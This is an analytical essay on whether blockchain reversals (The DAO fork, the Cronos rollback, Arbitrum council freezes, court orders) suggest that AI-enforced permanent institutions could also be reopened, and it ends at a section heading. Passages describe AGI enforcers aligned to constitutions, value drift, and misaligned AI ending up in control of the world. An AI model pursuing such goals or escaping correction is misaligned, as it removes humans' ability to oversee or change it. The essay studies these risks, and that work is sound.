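# Blockchain code-as-law and institutions enforced by advanced AI: how far the precedent carries over

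## Rules run by a blockchain and rules enforced by AI

A blockchain is a public database that many computers keep and update together. Its best-known use is to record who owns units of a digital currency, such as bitcoin or Ethereum's ether. Some blockchains also run programs that can hold money and pay it out under rules that, in theory, nobody can change afterwards. An AI-enforced institution would be much larger in scope. AI systems would interpret and enforce a body of rules, with the means to compel compliance. No such institution exists, but people who think about the long-term future discuss the idea, some because they fear permanent rule by AI and others because they would like agreements, for example between rival states, that neither side could break.

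Blockchains come into that discussion because several of their supposedly unchangeable rules did change. This may suggest that an order enforced by AI would also turn out to be changeable, but the strength of that inference depends on how blockchains and AI enforcement work.

### How a blockchain executes a rule

The computers that keep the database are called nodes. Anyone may run a node on a permissionless blockchain such as Bitcoin or Ethereum. On a permissioned blockchain, an organisation or consortium decides who takes part, and it can alter rules and records much as the owner of any other database can. The promises of fixed rules are about permissionless blockchains.

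Ethereum's own documentation, in *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, follows a transaction from start to finish:

1. A user writes a transaction, which may be a payment or a request to run a stored program with certain inputs. The user signs it with a secret key and offers a fee.
2. A node checks the signature and checks that the sender can pay. It adds the transaction to a list of pending ones and passes it on to other nodes, which do the same.
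3. Every 12 seconds the protocol picks one validator at random. A validator is a participant who has put down 32 ether as a deposit. The chosen validator gathers pending transactions into a block, runs them, and sends out the block with the result.
4. The other nodes run the same transactions themselves and compare results. A randomly drawn committee of validators votes for the block if everything matches.
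5. Votes add up over periods of 32 such turns, a little over six minutes each. Once validators with two-thirds of all the deposited ether have backed a pair of checkpoints, the earlier checkpoint is final. An attacker who wanted to reverse it would have to sacrifice at least a third of all the ether on deposit.

The fourth step works only because the programs are deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output on every machine. eth2book.info's *Part 2*, a technical guide to Ethereum, describes the aim as tens of thousands of independent nodes proceeding in lockstep with identical ledgers. If a program looked up a share price on the web, it might get different answers in Oslo and in Lima a second later, and the nodes would never agree. Programs on a blockchain therefore have no direct access to the outside world. They get facts through an oracle, a service that reports on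 outside events, and if the oracle is wrong, the program runs on the wrong fact.

Bitcoin reaches agreement by another method, which Ethereum used until September 2022. Machines called miners race to solve a puzzle whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. The winner adds the next block, and nodes follow whichever chain took the most computing work to build. Miners, validators and those who run nodes are a blockchain's *operators*, the people and machines whose continued work keeps its rules running.

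A blockchain also depends on people outside the software. A chain counts as the real one because exchanges, developers and ordinary holders treat its entries as ownership. The Ethereum documentation describes how this could help against an attacker who has bought 51% of the deposited ether and can outvote everybody else. The honest validators could continue the minority chain, urge exchanges and applications to follow them, and destroy the attacker's deposit. In a December 2016 piece collected in *Proof of Stake*, Ethereum co-founder Buterin argues more broadly that social consensus protects any blockchain in the long run, whether or not its community admits it. He thought persuading the world that an attacker's chain came first would be about as hard as persuading it that the moon landings never happened.

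### Smart contracts, forks and code-as-law

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that holds assets and moves them when its conditions are met. *Technical intro to Ethereum*, a page of the project's documentation, compares it to a vending machine, where the right input triggers the programmed action. Rodrigues (2019), in *Law and the Blockchain*, gives the example of a contract that pays out nine ether if the Dow Jones Industrial Average reaches 30,000. The debtor can't refuse the payment, and it doesn't need a bank's approval. The blockchain executes a faulty program just as reliably. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), warns that a small bug in a smart contract can let strangers move the money or can lock it permanently, and that the consequences are often irreversible.

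There are, however, recognised ways to change what a blockchain does. A *hard fork* changes its rules or records in a way that old software rejects, so the chain splits unless everyone switches to the new software. A *soft fork* tightens the rules in a way that old software still accepts. If a network cut its maximum block size from one megabyte to half a megabyte, nodes running the old software would still accept the smaller blocks, and the chain could stay whole. Doubling the limit would take a hard fork, because those nodes would reject the bigger blocks.

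In a *rollback*, operators deliberately discard recent blocks they had already accepted, so that the transactions in them never count. The network also discards blocks in normal operation, when two appear at nearly the same moment and it keeps only one, but the transactions in the discarded block usually return to the pending list.

Code-as-law treats whatever a program executes as the binding outcome. The phrase comes from the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, who wrote in 2000 that in cyberspace "code is law", because software there determines what people can and cannot do. On an ordinary website, however, a company controls the code and can rewrite it at any time. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2024), in *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code*, call that rule *by* code. They contrast it with the rule *of* code on a public blockchain, where the same program binds everybody and no single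 operator can alter or stop it. In its strictest form, code-as-law allows no appeal, so if the program pays the wrong person, that person owns the money. Few lawyers expect courts to accept this completely. Hinkes (2021), writing about contract terms meant to make the code's result final, thought absolute deference to code might never be achievable, but that such terms could achieve it in all but a narrow set of circumstances by making a lawsuit less attractive than the alternatives.

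### How an AI-enforced institution would work

The main source for the AI side of the comparison is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. *AGI and Lock-in* assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. William MacAskill summarized the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a single dominant power, such as a country, company, alliance or world government, that wants to keep some constitution in force indefinitely, and he describes four things it would do.

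First, it would align an AGI to the constitution by training it to understand the text and to have the goal of enforcing it. Unlike a written constitution, an AGI can answer questions. Finnveden and colleagues point out that nobody today can find out what the Bible's writers would have thought of a dilemma raised by new technology, because writing preserves too little of what they believed. An AGI could spend a long time going over edge cases with the founders, then judge a new case centuries later. The constitution could contain nearly anything, and examples from Finnveden and colleagues include a ban on certain weapons, a requirement that decisions be democratic, and permanent reverence for a particular religion.

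The second step is to give AI the power to enforce the constitution. In MacAskill's version, the AGI might run the country outright, or every military and police robot might have the constitution built into its design and refer unclear cases to the AGI. The robots would also watch for anyone building military or police AI with other loyalties.

Third, the dominant power would store copies of the AGI's neural weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in many places, so that no fire or earthquake could destroy them all. Redundancy also limits errors from random hardware faults. If several machines repeat each step of a computation and pass on the most common answer, the error rate falls exponentially with the number of machines. To keep the overall error rate constant over *w* steps, the number of machines only has to grow with log *w*, so the total work is proportional to *w* log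 *w*. Finnveden and colleagues consider that manageable even when *w* is huge.

The last step is to reload the original. AI systems that work in the world have to learn, and learning might shift what they aim at. So the institution would from time to time start up the first, untouched version and have it check whether its successors still hold to the constitution. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what they meant, where the United States has to make do with a Supreme Court. (The 2023 work adds other safeguards, such as frequent resets and majority votes among copies.)

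Treaties could work the same way. Two countries would align their military and police AI with the text of an agreement, and each would need a way to verify that the other had done so. MacAskill thinks this is possible in principle, given much better methods for reading an AI's goals from its weights. He also thinks both sides would want some such treaties to avoid the waste of war.

Finnveden and colleagues argue mostly about "feasibility as opposed to likelihood". They claim that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an AI-enforced institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years and perhaps trillions. They discuss only briefly whether anyone would want to set one up. They think the case is solid that information could be preserved and that a *dominant institution*, one with uncontested military and economic superiority,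 could be defended. They are least sure that people can align an AGI in the first place, a problem with no solution yet, or that it would stay aligned. MacAskill says a little more about likelihood. He finds it reasonably likely that a global hegemon will arise in the decades after AGI, but he doesn't go as far as predicting that it would set up such an institution.

### What counts as lock-in

Both works call the result lock-in and define it the same way. A feature of the long-term future is locked in at a certain time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out, and much less afterward, with far fewer possibilities that have more than a trivial probability. Human extinction would be a lock-in event under this definition. So would the moment after which every powerful actor holds values from some narrow range and is very unlikely ever to adopt others.

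The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier used "lock-in" for a state in which key aspects of civilisation are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid describing it as impossible to change because that raises the question of who is unable to make the change. Suppose the rulers of a stable regime could abolish it tomorrow, but they, or the AI systems they built, are certain never to choose to. The regime is still locked in, even though in one sense it could be changed.

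This makes the test for "reopening" harder than it first looks. An *escape route* is any way people change or avoid an arrangement that was meant to be fixed. An escape route that exists on paper doesn't show that a lock-in has failed unless there is also some real chance that people will use it. The definition also allows for the opposite case, in which an institution is stable against everything except, say, a popular vote, and how open its future is depends on how undecided the voters are.

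Blockchains have never locked in anything on this scale. The terms of an investment fund are not a feature of the long-term future, so reversing them did not undo a lock-in. Both cases, however, involve a promise that the people subject to a rule will be unable to set it aside.

### Which side is the clever one

People have compared blockchains with AI since about the time of the first major crisis over code-as-law. In June 2016 an attacker drained money from The DAO, an investment fund made of smart contracts on Ethereum. On 4 July, while a hard fork to recover the money was still a proposal, Buterin published an essay arguing that blockchain designers and AI risk researchers should talk to each other more. He wrote that both groups face fundamentally the same problem of how to regulate a very complex and very smart system with a simple one that is inflexible once it exists.

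In AI safety, as Buterin described it, the simple system meant to control smarter agents is a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes and is meant to guide a superintelligent agent. An agent told to cure cancer may conclude that killing everyone is the most reliable method, and if that is forbidden, it may freeze everyone instead. On a blockchain, the simple system is the protocol, and the smarter agents are the validators and traders who respond to its incentives in whatever way suits them. The DAO fitted this pattern because its developers intended one use for the function that let members split off from the fund, but the code permitted another. Buterin roughly compared AI safety to agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, and blockchain design to agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150.

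On Ethereum, the people subject to the rules are more intelligent than the software that enforces them. That is why an attacker could find a use for The DAO's code that its programmers had missed, and why everyone else could then look for a way around the result. In an AI-enforced institution, the enforcer has the advantage in intelligence, though it need not be a large one. Finnveden and colleagues assume AI of only about human level, but in numbers that far exceed the human population, and they assume the institution no longer depends on people, who might refuse, for any task.

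Buterin's problem remains in this setting, but it moves to the founding, when people have to give a smart enforcer a goal that it will fulfil only in ways they intended. Failure at that stage would hardly offer a way out. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if humanity keeps building more capable AI without solving alignment, misaligned AI is more likely to end up in charge of the world than ordinary human politics is to return.

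### The argument from precedent

Anyone who takes comfort (or, in the case of treaties, discouragement) from what happened to blockchains is relying on something like this:

1. People presented the rules of certain blockchains and smart contracts as fixed.
2. People later reopened some of those rules.
3. They could do so because the enforcer was blind to the world, literal, run by people and easy to copy.
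4. AI-enforced institutions share those features.

Therefore, people could reopen AI-enforced institutions too.

Good evidence supports the first premise. More than 11,000 people put over $150 million into The DAO, according to Porter Wright's *Avoiding smart contract conflicts despite ambiguity*, and when they joined they agreed that its terms were those "set forth in the smart contract code". Rodrigues says The DAO promised that its code was unalterable "law" on which all participants could rely. An early definition of a blockchain by Buterin includes a very strong guarantee that programs will keep running exactly as the protocol specifies. The second premise is well documented, and its best-known example is the hard fork that recovered The DAO's money.

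The third claim is about causes, and it combines four. A smart contract has no information except what users and oracles feed it. It runs as written, whatever its programmers intended. The network's operators can install different software. And since the ledger is public, a dissatisfied group can copy the whole history and start again; De Filippi and colleagues note that a single surviving copy is enough to rebuild the network. If each of these features was enough by itself to make a reopening possible, an AI enforcer would have to lack all four before the precedent stopped applying, but if the reopenings needed several at once, lacking one might be enough.

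The fourth premise looks the most doubtful, because nearly every part of the recipe seems to make it false. MacAskill's enforcer watches for violations, considers what the founders meant and commands its own robots. Of the four features, only ease of copying plainly carries over, and the enforcer keeps the copies so that nobody can destroy it.

Still, an AI-enforced institution might not be permanent even if the fourth premise is false. The argument would lose its support, but its conclusion could be true for reasons that have no parallel on a blockchain. One possible reason is *value drift*, a change in what an AI system aims at, caused by learning, retraining or tampering. A smart contract has no aims, and if its operators leave the protocol alone, it will respond to a given input in ten years exactly as it does today.

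## How fixed blockchain arrangements were reopened

The argument from precedent is about supposedly fixed rules that people later reopened, and its first three premises concern past events. The DAO is the natural first case because its terms put the code above everything else and the people trying to rescue its money went through three methods in under five weeks.

### The DAO

The DAO was a fund with no managers. People bought its tokens with ether, and token holders would vote on which projects to finance. By the time the sale closed in late May 2016, the fund held about 14% of all ether.

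A member who disliked the majority's choices could leave through a function that moved the member's share into a new fund, called a child DAO. The function had its steps in the wrong order. It moved the share, then paid any reward due to the member, and only then set the member's balance to zero. On Ethereum, the recipient of a payment can be a program, which runs when the payment arrives. On 17 June an attacker used a program that responded to each reward payment by calling the function again. The balance had not yet been set to zero, so The DAO's contract moved the same share again each time. A member with 100 ether who made 20 calls this way would leave with 2,000.

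Within hours the attacker had moved about 3.6 million ether, worth between $50 million and $60 million, into a child DAO. No node had malfunctioned and nobody had stolen a key. Soon afterward, someone claiming to be the attacker wrote an anonymous letter calling the ether a legitimate reward for reading the code carefully. Nobody established who wrote it, but the argument wasn't absurd under The DAO's own terms.

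No one could withdraw from the child DAO for several weeks, which gave everyone else time to respond. From 21 June, a group of programmers calling themselves the Robin Hood Group exploited the same flaw as the attacker to move most of the remaining ether, roughly 7 million, into child DAOs they controlled, so that they could return it later. They needed no vote and no change to Ethereum's rules. But they could save only what the attacker hadn't already taken, and their child DAOs ran the same faulty code.

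The second method was a soft fork, under which miners would refuse any transaction that took money out of The DAO or its child DAOs. Developers released the software and many miners signalled support. On 28 June, researchers pointed out that miners would have to run a transaction to find out whether it touched The DAO, and if it did, they would have to discard it without collecting a fee. Anyone could therefore overload miners for free by sending transactions that ran long calculations before a forbidden step, so the developers dropped the plan.

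The remaining option was a hard fork. At block 1,920,000, the new software would move about 12 million ether from The DAO and its child DAOs to a contract that could only pay holders one ether for every 100 DAO tokens. Ether holders could vote on the fork through a website called Carbonvote, which weighted votes by the amount of ether behind them. About 87% of the vote was in favour, but the voters held only around 5% of all ether, and the result was not binding. The outcome depended on which software people installed. The fork took effect on 20 July, and Buterin later reported that roughly 85% of miners were working on the new chain.

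The fork changed only who ended up controlling the ether. It did not roll back the chain, so Ethereum's history still includes the transactions of 17 June and everything that unrelated users did in the following month.

A minority refused to switch. They argued that the attack had broken none of the network's rules, so there was nothing to repair. Since anyone can copy a public ledger, they kept running the old software, and their chain became known as Ethereum Classic. Poloniex, a large exchange, began trading its coin within days. The attacker kept the 3.6 million coins on that chain. The hard fork thus reopened the arrangement only for the people who moved to the new chain.

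Circumstances favoured the fork's supporters. The money stayed in accounts that everyone could identify, and the fund was so large that its failure threatened Ethereum as a whole. Ethereum was also ten days short of its first anniversary, so less had been built on it that a split could break.

### Rewinding a chain

Ethereum's developers took a month to carry out a reversal that left the blockchain's transaction history unchanged. Ten years later, the validators of Cronos, a smaller blockchain with close ties to the exchange Crypto.com, took less than a day to erase nearly two hours of transaction history.

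On 30 August 2026 somebody attacked Tectonic, the largest lending market on the Cronos blockchain. Tectonic's users leave one token as collateral and borrow a fraction of its value in another. Its contracts get the value of the collateral from a price feed, a kind of oracle. *The $120 million Tectonic hack that shut down Cronos* (2026), by the blockchain data company Bitquery, traces the attack. The attacker used $1.4 million of borrowed money to push up the price of TONIC, Tectonic's own thinly traded token, to almost 300 times its starting level. The feed passed on the new price, so Tectonic's contracts valued the attacker's TONIC at hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacker then borrowed everything in all nine lending pools in a single transaction.

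The Tectonic exploit caused a loss of $120.4 million, a figure Cronos confirmed in a post-mortem covered in The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026). Early reports put the loss at around $75 million because they counted only the part that went to one wallet.

The Cronos team noticed the theft about 36 minutes after it happened. In what Cronos Network (2026) called a "validator-consensus emergency action", the validators stopped producing blocks, agreed to return to the last block before the attack, and restarted from there about 11 hours after the attack had begun. They discarded 10,961 blocks, which held every transaction from a period of 1 hour and 54 minutes, including those of people who had nothing to do with Tectonic. Bitquery found that the rollback also put the $5 million of real money used as the first collateral back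 in the attacker's wallet, because it had reached Cronos before the cut-off.

The rollback undid about $111.2 million of the theft. Another $9.19 million by Cronos's count, or $8.3 million by Bitquery's, had already left through a bridge, a service that takes in tokens on one blockchain and pays out their equivalent on another. That money was on Ethereum, which Cronos validators don't control. The attacker's last transfer cleared 83 seconds before the chain stopped, and within a week most of the ether taken out had gone into Tornado Cash, a service that hides where ether comes from.

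Few people had to agree to halt the Cronos blockchain after the Tectonic theft. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* notes that Cronos has relatively few validators and that Crypto.com controls many of them. Cronos called the halt a hard decision that meant weighing "the finality users expect from a chain against the funds at risk".

Flow, another blockchain, planned a rollback after a $3.9 million exploit in December 2025 but had to abandon it. According to Particle.news' *Flow Abandons Rollback After $3.9M Exploit, Starts Phased Recovery*, bridge operators and legal advisers opposed the plan because it would have doubled some balances. For example, if someone had moved $100 from Flow to Ethereum during the period to be erased, the rollback would have restored the $100 on Flow while leaving $100 on Ethereum, and the bridge would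 have been short by $100. Flow's validators approved a software upgrade instead, and the recovery then centred on destroying the fraudulent tokens and restricting the accounts involved, with legitimate transactions left in place. The people who ran Flow therefore still overrode the code's result, but more selectively than they had first planned.

### Keys that outrank the owner's key

On most blockchains, only a person's secret key can move their ether. Arbitrum One, a cheaper network that runs on top of Ethereum, is an exception. It depends on a set of contracts on Ethereum, including the Inbox, which carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum. In an emergency, a 12-person Security Council can replace those contracts immediately if nine members sign.

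The council first used this power to take ether from someone's address in April 2026. A thief had stolen about $292 million from a project called Kelp DAO, and 30,765 ether of it was sitting on Arbitrum, worth about $71.1 million according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). The council's own statement, Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), describes three steps:

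1. The council replaced the Inbox with a version that had one extra function, which could send a message as though it came from any address the council chose.
2. It used that function to order a transfer from the thief's address to one that only a later vote could unlock.
3. It put the original Inbox back.

All of this happened in a single Ethereum transaction, so no one else could use the altered contract. The council did it without the thief's key.

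Most people who replied to the announcement were pleased, but several were also uneasy. Robby Greenfield pointed out that nothing in the mechanism limits it to stolen money and called the scope of the council's power "effectively unlimited". Others asked who may request such an action, whether the authorities had requested this one, and what would stop the council from acting in a less clear-cut case. One supporter answered that everyone had known about the council from the start.

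The council did the same thing again on 30 October, after a much bigger theft. Binance's *Security Incident Update* estimated that attackers had taken about $6.3 billion from the exchange, and some of it was on Arbitrum. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026) reports that the council moved 8,425 ether and about 74.56 million ARB, Arbitrum's own token. Brooks (2026), in *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*, puts their value at $30 million. The thief could not have prevented the transfer by signing transactions in advance. Transactions from an address carry serial numbers, and the council's forced transfers used up the next ones, which invalidated any transaction already signed for those numbers.

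The council can freeze assets in this way, but only a vote of ARB holders can release them. Binance asked for such a vote on 5 November. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that by 2 December, two days before voting was due to close, holders had cast 160.6 million ARB in favour, above the quorum of 150 million. If the vote passed, the transfer would still have to wait at least 18 days. It also depended on agreements to indemnify the council members. An injunction from the courts of Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial free zone, complicated it further.

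Companies can do something similar with tokens they issue themselves. Tether and Circle issue tokens that they promise to redeem for dollars, and the tokens' contracts include a blacklist of addresses that cannot move their balances. Both companies began blacklisting within an hour of the Binance theft, according to Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026). The analytics company Elliptic estimated that $6.43 billion was stolen and that 44% of it was frozen. Arbitrum accounted for only about 1% of the frozen money.

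Polygon, a network that also held some of the Binance money, has no council that could send a transfer on the thief's behalf, so Polygon Labs proposed a hard fork called Salvador. It concerns five addresses that are already blocked, four connected to security incidents at the betting site Polymarket and one to the Binance theft. EconoTimes' *Polygon Sets Dec. 3 Salvador Test Ahead of Targeted POL Recovery Rollout* (2026) explains that nodes running the new software would reject anything signed with the old keys to those addresses. A small program installed at each address would then let anyone trigger a transfer, but only to a destination fixed beforehand. At the start of December the fork was still a plan, with Polygon Labs scheduling a test for 3 December and aiming to put the fork into effect on 10 December. If it goes ahead, it will be the closest case in this group to the DAO fork, because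 it too rewrites ownership only at named addresses.

### Orders from a court

Courts cannot edit a ledger, but they can give orders to people who hold keys. In February 2022 a thief exploited Wormhole, a bridge between blockchains, and took 120,000 ether, worth more than $320 million. The thief later put some of the proceeds into vaults on Ethereum and managed the vaults with an automation service from Oasis, a company that ran a website for them. Oasis could still upgrade the contracts behind that service if four of 12 keyholders agreed.

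On 21 February 2023 the High Court of England and Wales ordered Oasis to take all necessary steps to retrieve the assets. Oasis complied the same day, when its keyholders used the upgrade power to move the vaults to a third party that the court had authorised. The vaults contained about $225 million in collateral, or about $140 million after repayment of the loans against it. Oasis said afterwards that the access had existed only to protect users' assets in an attack, and that the retrieval was possible because of a previously unknown vulnerability in how the company had designed it. The thief had given Oasis this access by choosing a convenient automation service, and Oasis could not have retrieved the assets from an ordinary vault without the automation.

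In the Kelp case, a federal court in New York intervened when the 30,765 ether was already at the locked address and a preliminary poll of Arbitrum's token holders had overwhelmingly approved sending it to a fund for the victims. On 1 May 2026, lawyers for people who hold judgments against North Korea served a restraining notice on "Arbitrum DAO", the body of token holders who govern the network. Presumably they regarded the ether as North Korean loot that should go towards their unpaid judgments. Aave Labs' *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026), a revised proposal to the token holders, reports that Aave, whose lending market the theft had also hit, asked the court to cancel the notice. On 8 May the judge let the vote go ahead, but only for a transfer to Aave's American company, which would then be bound by the notice itself. She also declared that voting or taking part would not violate the notice.

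The original proposal would have sent the ether to a wallet with four keyholders from different organisations, but its backers rewrote it to comply with the order. The threat of legal liability was enough to change what the token holders voted on, without any judge altering the code. Such a threat works only on people and companies that a court can find.

### Attempts that failed

Reversals have also failed for lack of agreement, even where the technical problem was small. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed a program that hundreds of wallets made by the company Parity relied on, which froze about 514,000 ether, then worth around $150 million. Ethereum's community rejected proposals to unfreeze the ether, including one in 2018 that lost an informal vote of ether holders by roughly 55% to 39%, and it is still frozen.

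In an older case, from 2011, a thief took 79,956 bitcoins from Mt. Gox, then an important exchange. The coins have stayed at the same address since and are worth about $4.5 billion at early December 2026 prices. In February 2026 Mark Karpelès, who ran Mt. Gox when it collapsed, proposed a hard fork that would let the exchange's bankruptcy administrators spend them. He made the proposal, *Allow recovery of MtGox stolen funds (79,956 BTC)*, under his online name (MagicalTux, 2026). The change took fewer than 50 lines of logic, applied to a single address, and would take effect only once the community agreed on a starting date.

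Karpelès made a reasonable case. Nobody disputes that the coins were stolen, and a court in Japan already supervises payments to creditors, so there is an existing way to return the money. He also described a deadlock in which the trustee would not pursue the coins without some assurance that Bitcoin's users would accept a fork, while the users had no concrete proposal to consider. But he listed strong objections too. Every node would have to upgrade for the benefit of one group of creditors. Victims of other thefts would ask for the same treatment, and somebody would have to decide which of them deserved it. Most importantly, people value Bitcoin partly because they expect that nobody will change the rules to redirect particular coins.

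An automated filter closed the proposal within a minute, and the project locked the page the same day, so there was never a decision on these points. One member commented that such an idea belonged on the developers' mailing list. We can infer little from this about how a proper debate would have gone, though the trustee's reluctance suggests that he didn't expect to win one.

Bitcoin's users have made exceptions before, as Karpelès pointed out. In August 2010, when Bitcoin was 19 months old, somebody used an arithmetic bug to create more than 184 billion bitcoins in a system that should never have more than 21 million. Developers released a fix within hours, and miners abandoned the chain that contained the extra coins. The bug threatened to make every holder's coins worthless, whereas the Mt. Gox theft harmed only the exchange's customers.

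The operators of THORChain, a network for swapping coins between blockchains, had to decide whether to block further swaps of stolen money. After thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, they used THORChain to convert much of it from ether into bitcoin. About three operators voted to halt trading in ether, which was enough to stop it. Soon afterwards about four voted to reverse the halt, and the swaps continued. The operators had the power to intervene, but enough of them preferred not to, whether out of principle or because the trades earned them fees.

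### The routes and their conditions

The table includes Ethereum Classic because people can also escape an arrangement by moving to another chain or staying on an old one. Ethereum Classic's users stayed on the old chain to avoid the fork.

| Route | Case | Who acted | What it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the same flaw | The DAO counter-drain, June 2016 | Volunteer programmers | A flaw that was still open, and money still in the fund |
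| Hard fork | The DAO, July 2016 | Developers, miners, exchanges and users | Stolen ether stuck in known accounts, and most of the network willing to install new software |
| Keeping the old chain | Ethereum Classic, July 2016 | Dissenting miners and holders | A public ledger, enough miners to extend it, and an exchange to trade the coin |
| Rollback | Cronos, August 2026 | Validators | A few validators who could agree within hours, and assets that had not left the chain |
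| Emergency power | Arbitrum, April and October 2026 | Nine of 12 council members | An existing power to replace core contracts, and assets that had not left the network |
| Issuer's blacklist | Binance theft, October 2026 | Tether and Circle | A company with control over its own token |
| Recovery fork | Polygon, planned for December 2026 | Polygon Labs and node operators | Assets held at blocked addresses, and nodes that install the new software |
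| Court order to keyholders | Oasis, February 2023 | High Court and Oasis | A company within the court's reach that could upgrade the contracts |
| Court limits on a vote | Kelp ether, May 2026 | Federal court, Aave and token holders | Voters and a recipient with reason to fear the court |

The first premise, that people presented the rules as fixed, fits some of these cases much better than others. It fits The DAO best, because the fork went against the terms that its investors had accepted. It fits Cronos fairly well, since its own team accepted that users expect a chain to be final. Arbitrum is a weaker example, because the council's emergency power was public before it was ever used. Much the same is true of Tether and Circle. In all three cases, people changed the outcome by using a power that the arrangement already included.

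The second premise holds. People did reopen several of these arrangements, in some cases within hours, and one clear success would have been enough.

The third premise gave four reasons why fixed blockchain arrangements could be reopened: the enforcer could not observe the world, executed code literally, was run by people and was easy to copy. Being run by people mattered most. Every successful reversal in the table, except the counter-drain, went through somebody who operated the network or held a key that outranked the user's. The counter-drain depended on literal execution, because The DAO's contract did not distinguish between a rescuer and a thief. The enforcer's inability to observe the world helps explain how the Tectonic attack succeeded, since the contracts could not detect that the price was absurd, but it did not help the people who reversed the attack. Ethereum Classic survived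 because the enforcer was easy to copy.

The premise omits two further conditions for a reversal. First, the people acting had to be able to reach the assets, which is why 83 seconds mattered on Cronos and a waiting period mattered for The DAO. Second, they had to want the reversal enough to accept its drawbacks. A Bitcoin fork could have reassigned the Mt. Gox coins at any time in the past 15 years, but there has not been enough agreement to do it.

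### How far the sample can be trusted

The table has nine rows, one of which is still a plan. Three rows come from The DAO, three involve the Binance theft and two involve Arbitrum, so the cases are far from independent. Nearly all of them concern stolen money, with an identifiable victim and a thief whom almost nobody wanted to defend. The people with the power to act were mostly on the victim's side, or at least had no stake in the thief's success. No group in these cases reopened a rule against the wishes of the people in charge of the network, which is what opponents of a permanent AI-enforced order would have to do.

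The Parity case is some evidence of how much this matters. The loss was an accident, so no thief stood to gain if it was left unreversed, but Ethereum's community still refused to make an exception.

Small and young networks are also over-represented. Cronos has few validators, and both Ethereum in 2016 and Bitcoin in 2010 were less than two years old when their operators stepped in. In late July and early August 2026, thieves took $116 million in bitcoin from more than 5,200 addresses belonging to users of Coldcard, a device for storing keys (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack*). That is nearly as much as Tectonic lost later in August, but Bitcoin has no small group of validators who could have rewound the chain for the victims. Polygon would be a useful counterexample if its fork succeeds, since it is an established network with many outside businesses on it.

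Most losses are also not reversed on the blockchain. By Elliptic's figures, 56% of the money from the Binance theft, or about $3.6 billion, escaped any freeze. Arbitrum's council froze roughly a quarter of what the Kelp thief took. DefiLlama, a data site, counted about 70 exploits and $746 million stolen in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures shown alongside Crypto Briefing's *Cronos DeFi Project MM.Finance Suffers $2M Exploit*. The Kelp ether that Arbitrum froze in that quarter was less than a tenth of the total, and freezing it did not by itself return it to anyone.

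These figures don't give a success rate for reversals, which would require a list of every serious attempt, including private requests that a developer refused. Dramatic rescues make the news, while victims who never ask for a fork because they know it would be refused leave no record. The cases are good evidence that a blockchain rule can be reopened despite a promise that it can't, but very poor evidence of how often that happens.

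How often people reopen an arrangement matters a great deal for lock-in, because the time spans are so long. Suppose there were a steady 1% chance each year that people would reopen a supposedly permanent order. Its chance of lasting 500 years would be less than 1% (0.99 to the power of 500). But if the annual chance fell towards zero once the enforcer was secure, as Finnveden and colleagues think it could, the order might last almost indefinitely. Ten years of reversed thefts can't show which case is closer to the truth, because every reversal took place under an enforcer that still needed people to keep it running.

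## What the enforcer can perceive

An enforcer's perception is its access to the facts its rules depend on. Enforcing a speed limit requires knowing how fast cars go, and enforcing a ban on certain weapons requires knowing what every factory that could make them is producing. Smart contracts have very little access to such facts, so people can get around them without changing the code. An AI enforcer would probably have far more, which is one of the more obvious reasons to doubt that the blockchain precedent carries over.

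### The oracle problem

A smart contract depends on oracles for outside facts, and the *oracle problem* is that nothing on the blockchain can establish whether an oracle's report is true. *An Extended Pattern Collection for Blockchain-based Applications* (2025), a catalogue of software designs, explains that validators can check the digital signature on a report, which shows who sent it and that nobody has altered it since, but can't check whether the report is correct.

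On 6 and 15 April 2026, according to DL News, temperature readings at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris rose sharply in the evening and quickly fell back. Users of Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, had bet on unexpected spikes and won. Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim report in *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* that the national weather agency filed a complaint about tampering. If someone did interfere with the sensor, every later digital step could have worked perfectly and still produced the wrong payout.

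*Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* (Caldarelli, 2025) reviews several remedies that engineers have tried. An early service called Oraclize supplied cryptographic proof that data had come unaltered from a particular source, but the source could still be wrong. Another, Orisi, relied on several reporters, but they could collude, or one person could pose as many. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit. The answer stands unless somebody challenges it within a set period, in which case holders of UMA's token vote. A lawsuit covered in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) alleges that people can manipulate Polymarket's process too.

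Each remedy moves the trust somewhere else. Caldarelli therefore calls the problem epistemological, meaning it concerns how anyone can know something, and thinks better engineering can reduce it but not remove it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) cites a count of 41 oracle manipulation attacks in 2022 that took more than $400 million.

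Even an honest oracle would usually leave out most of what a court would ask about. A transfer counts as valid if it carries the right signature, and a thief with a stolen key produces the same signature as the owner. The ledger doesn't record whether someone threatened or deceived the owner into signing.

### Settling outside the ledger

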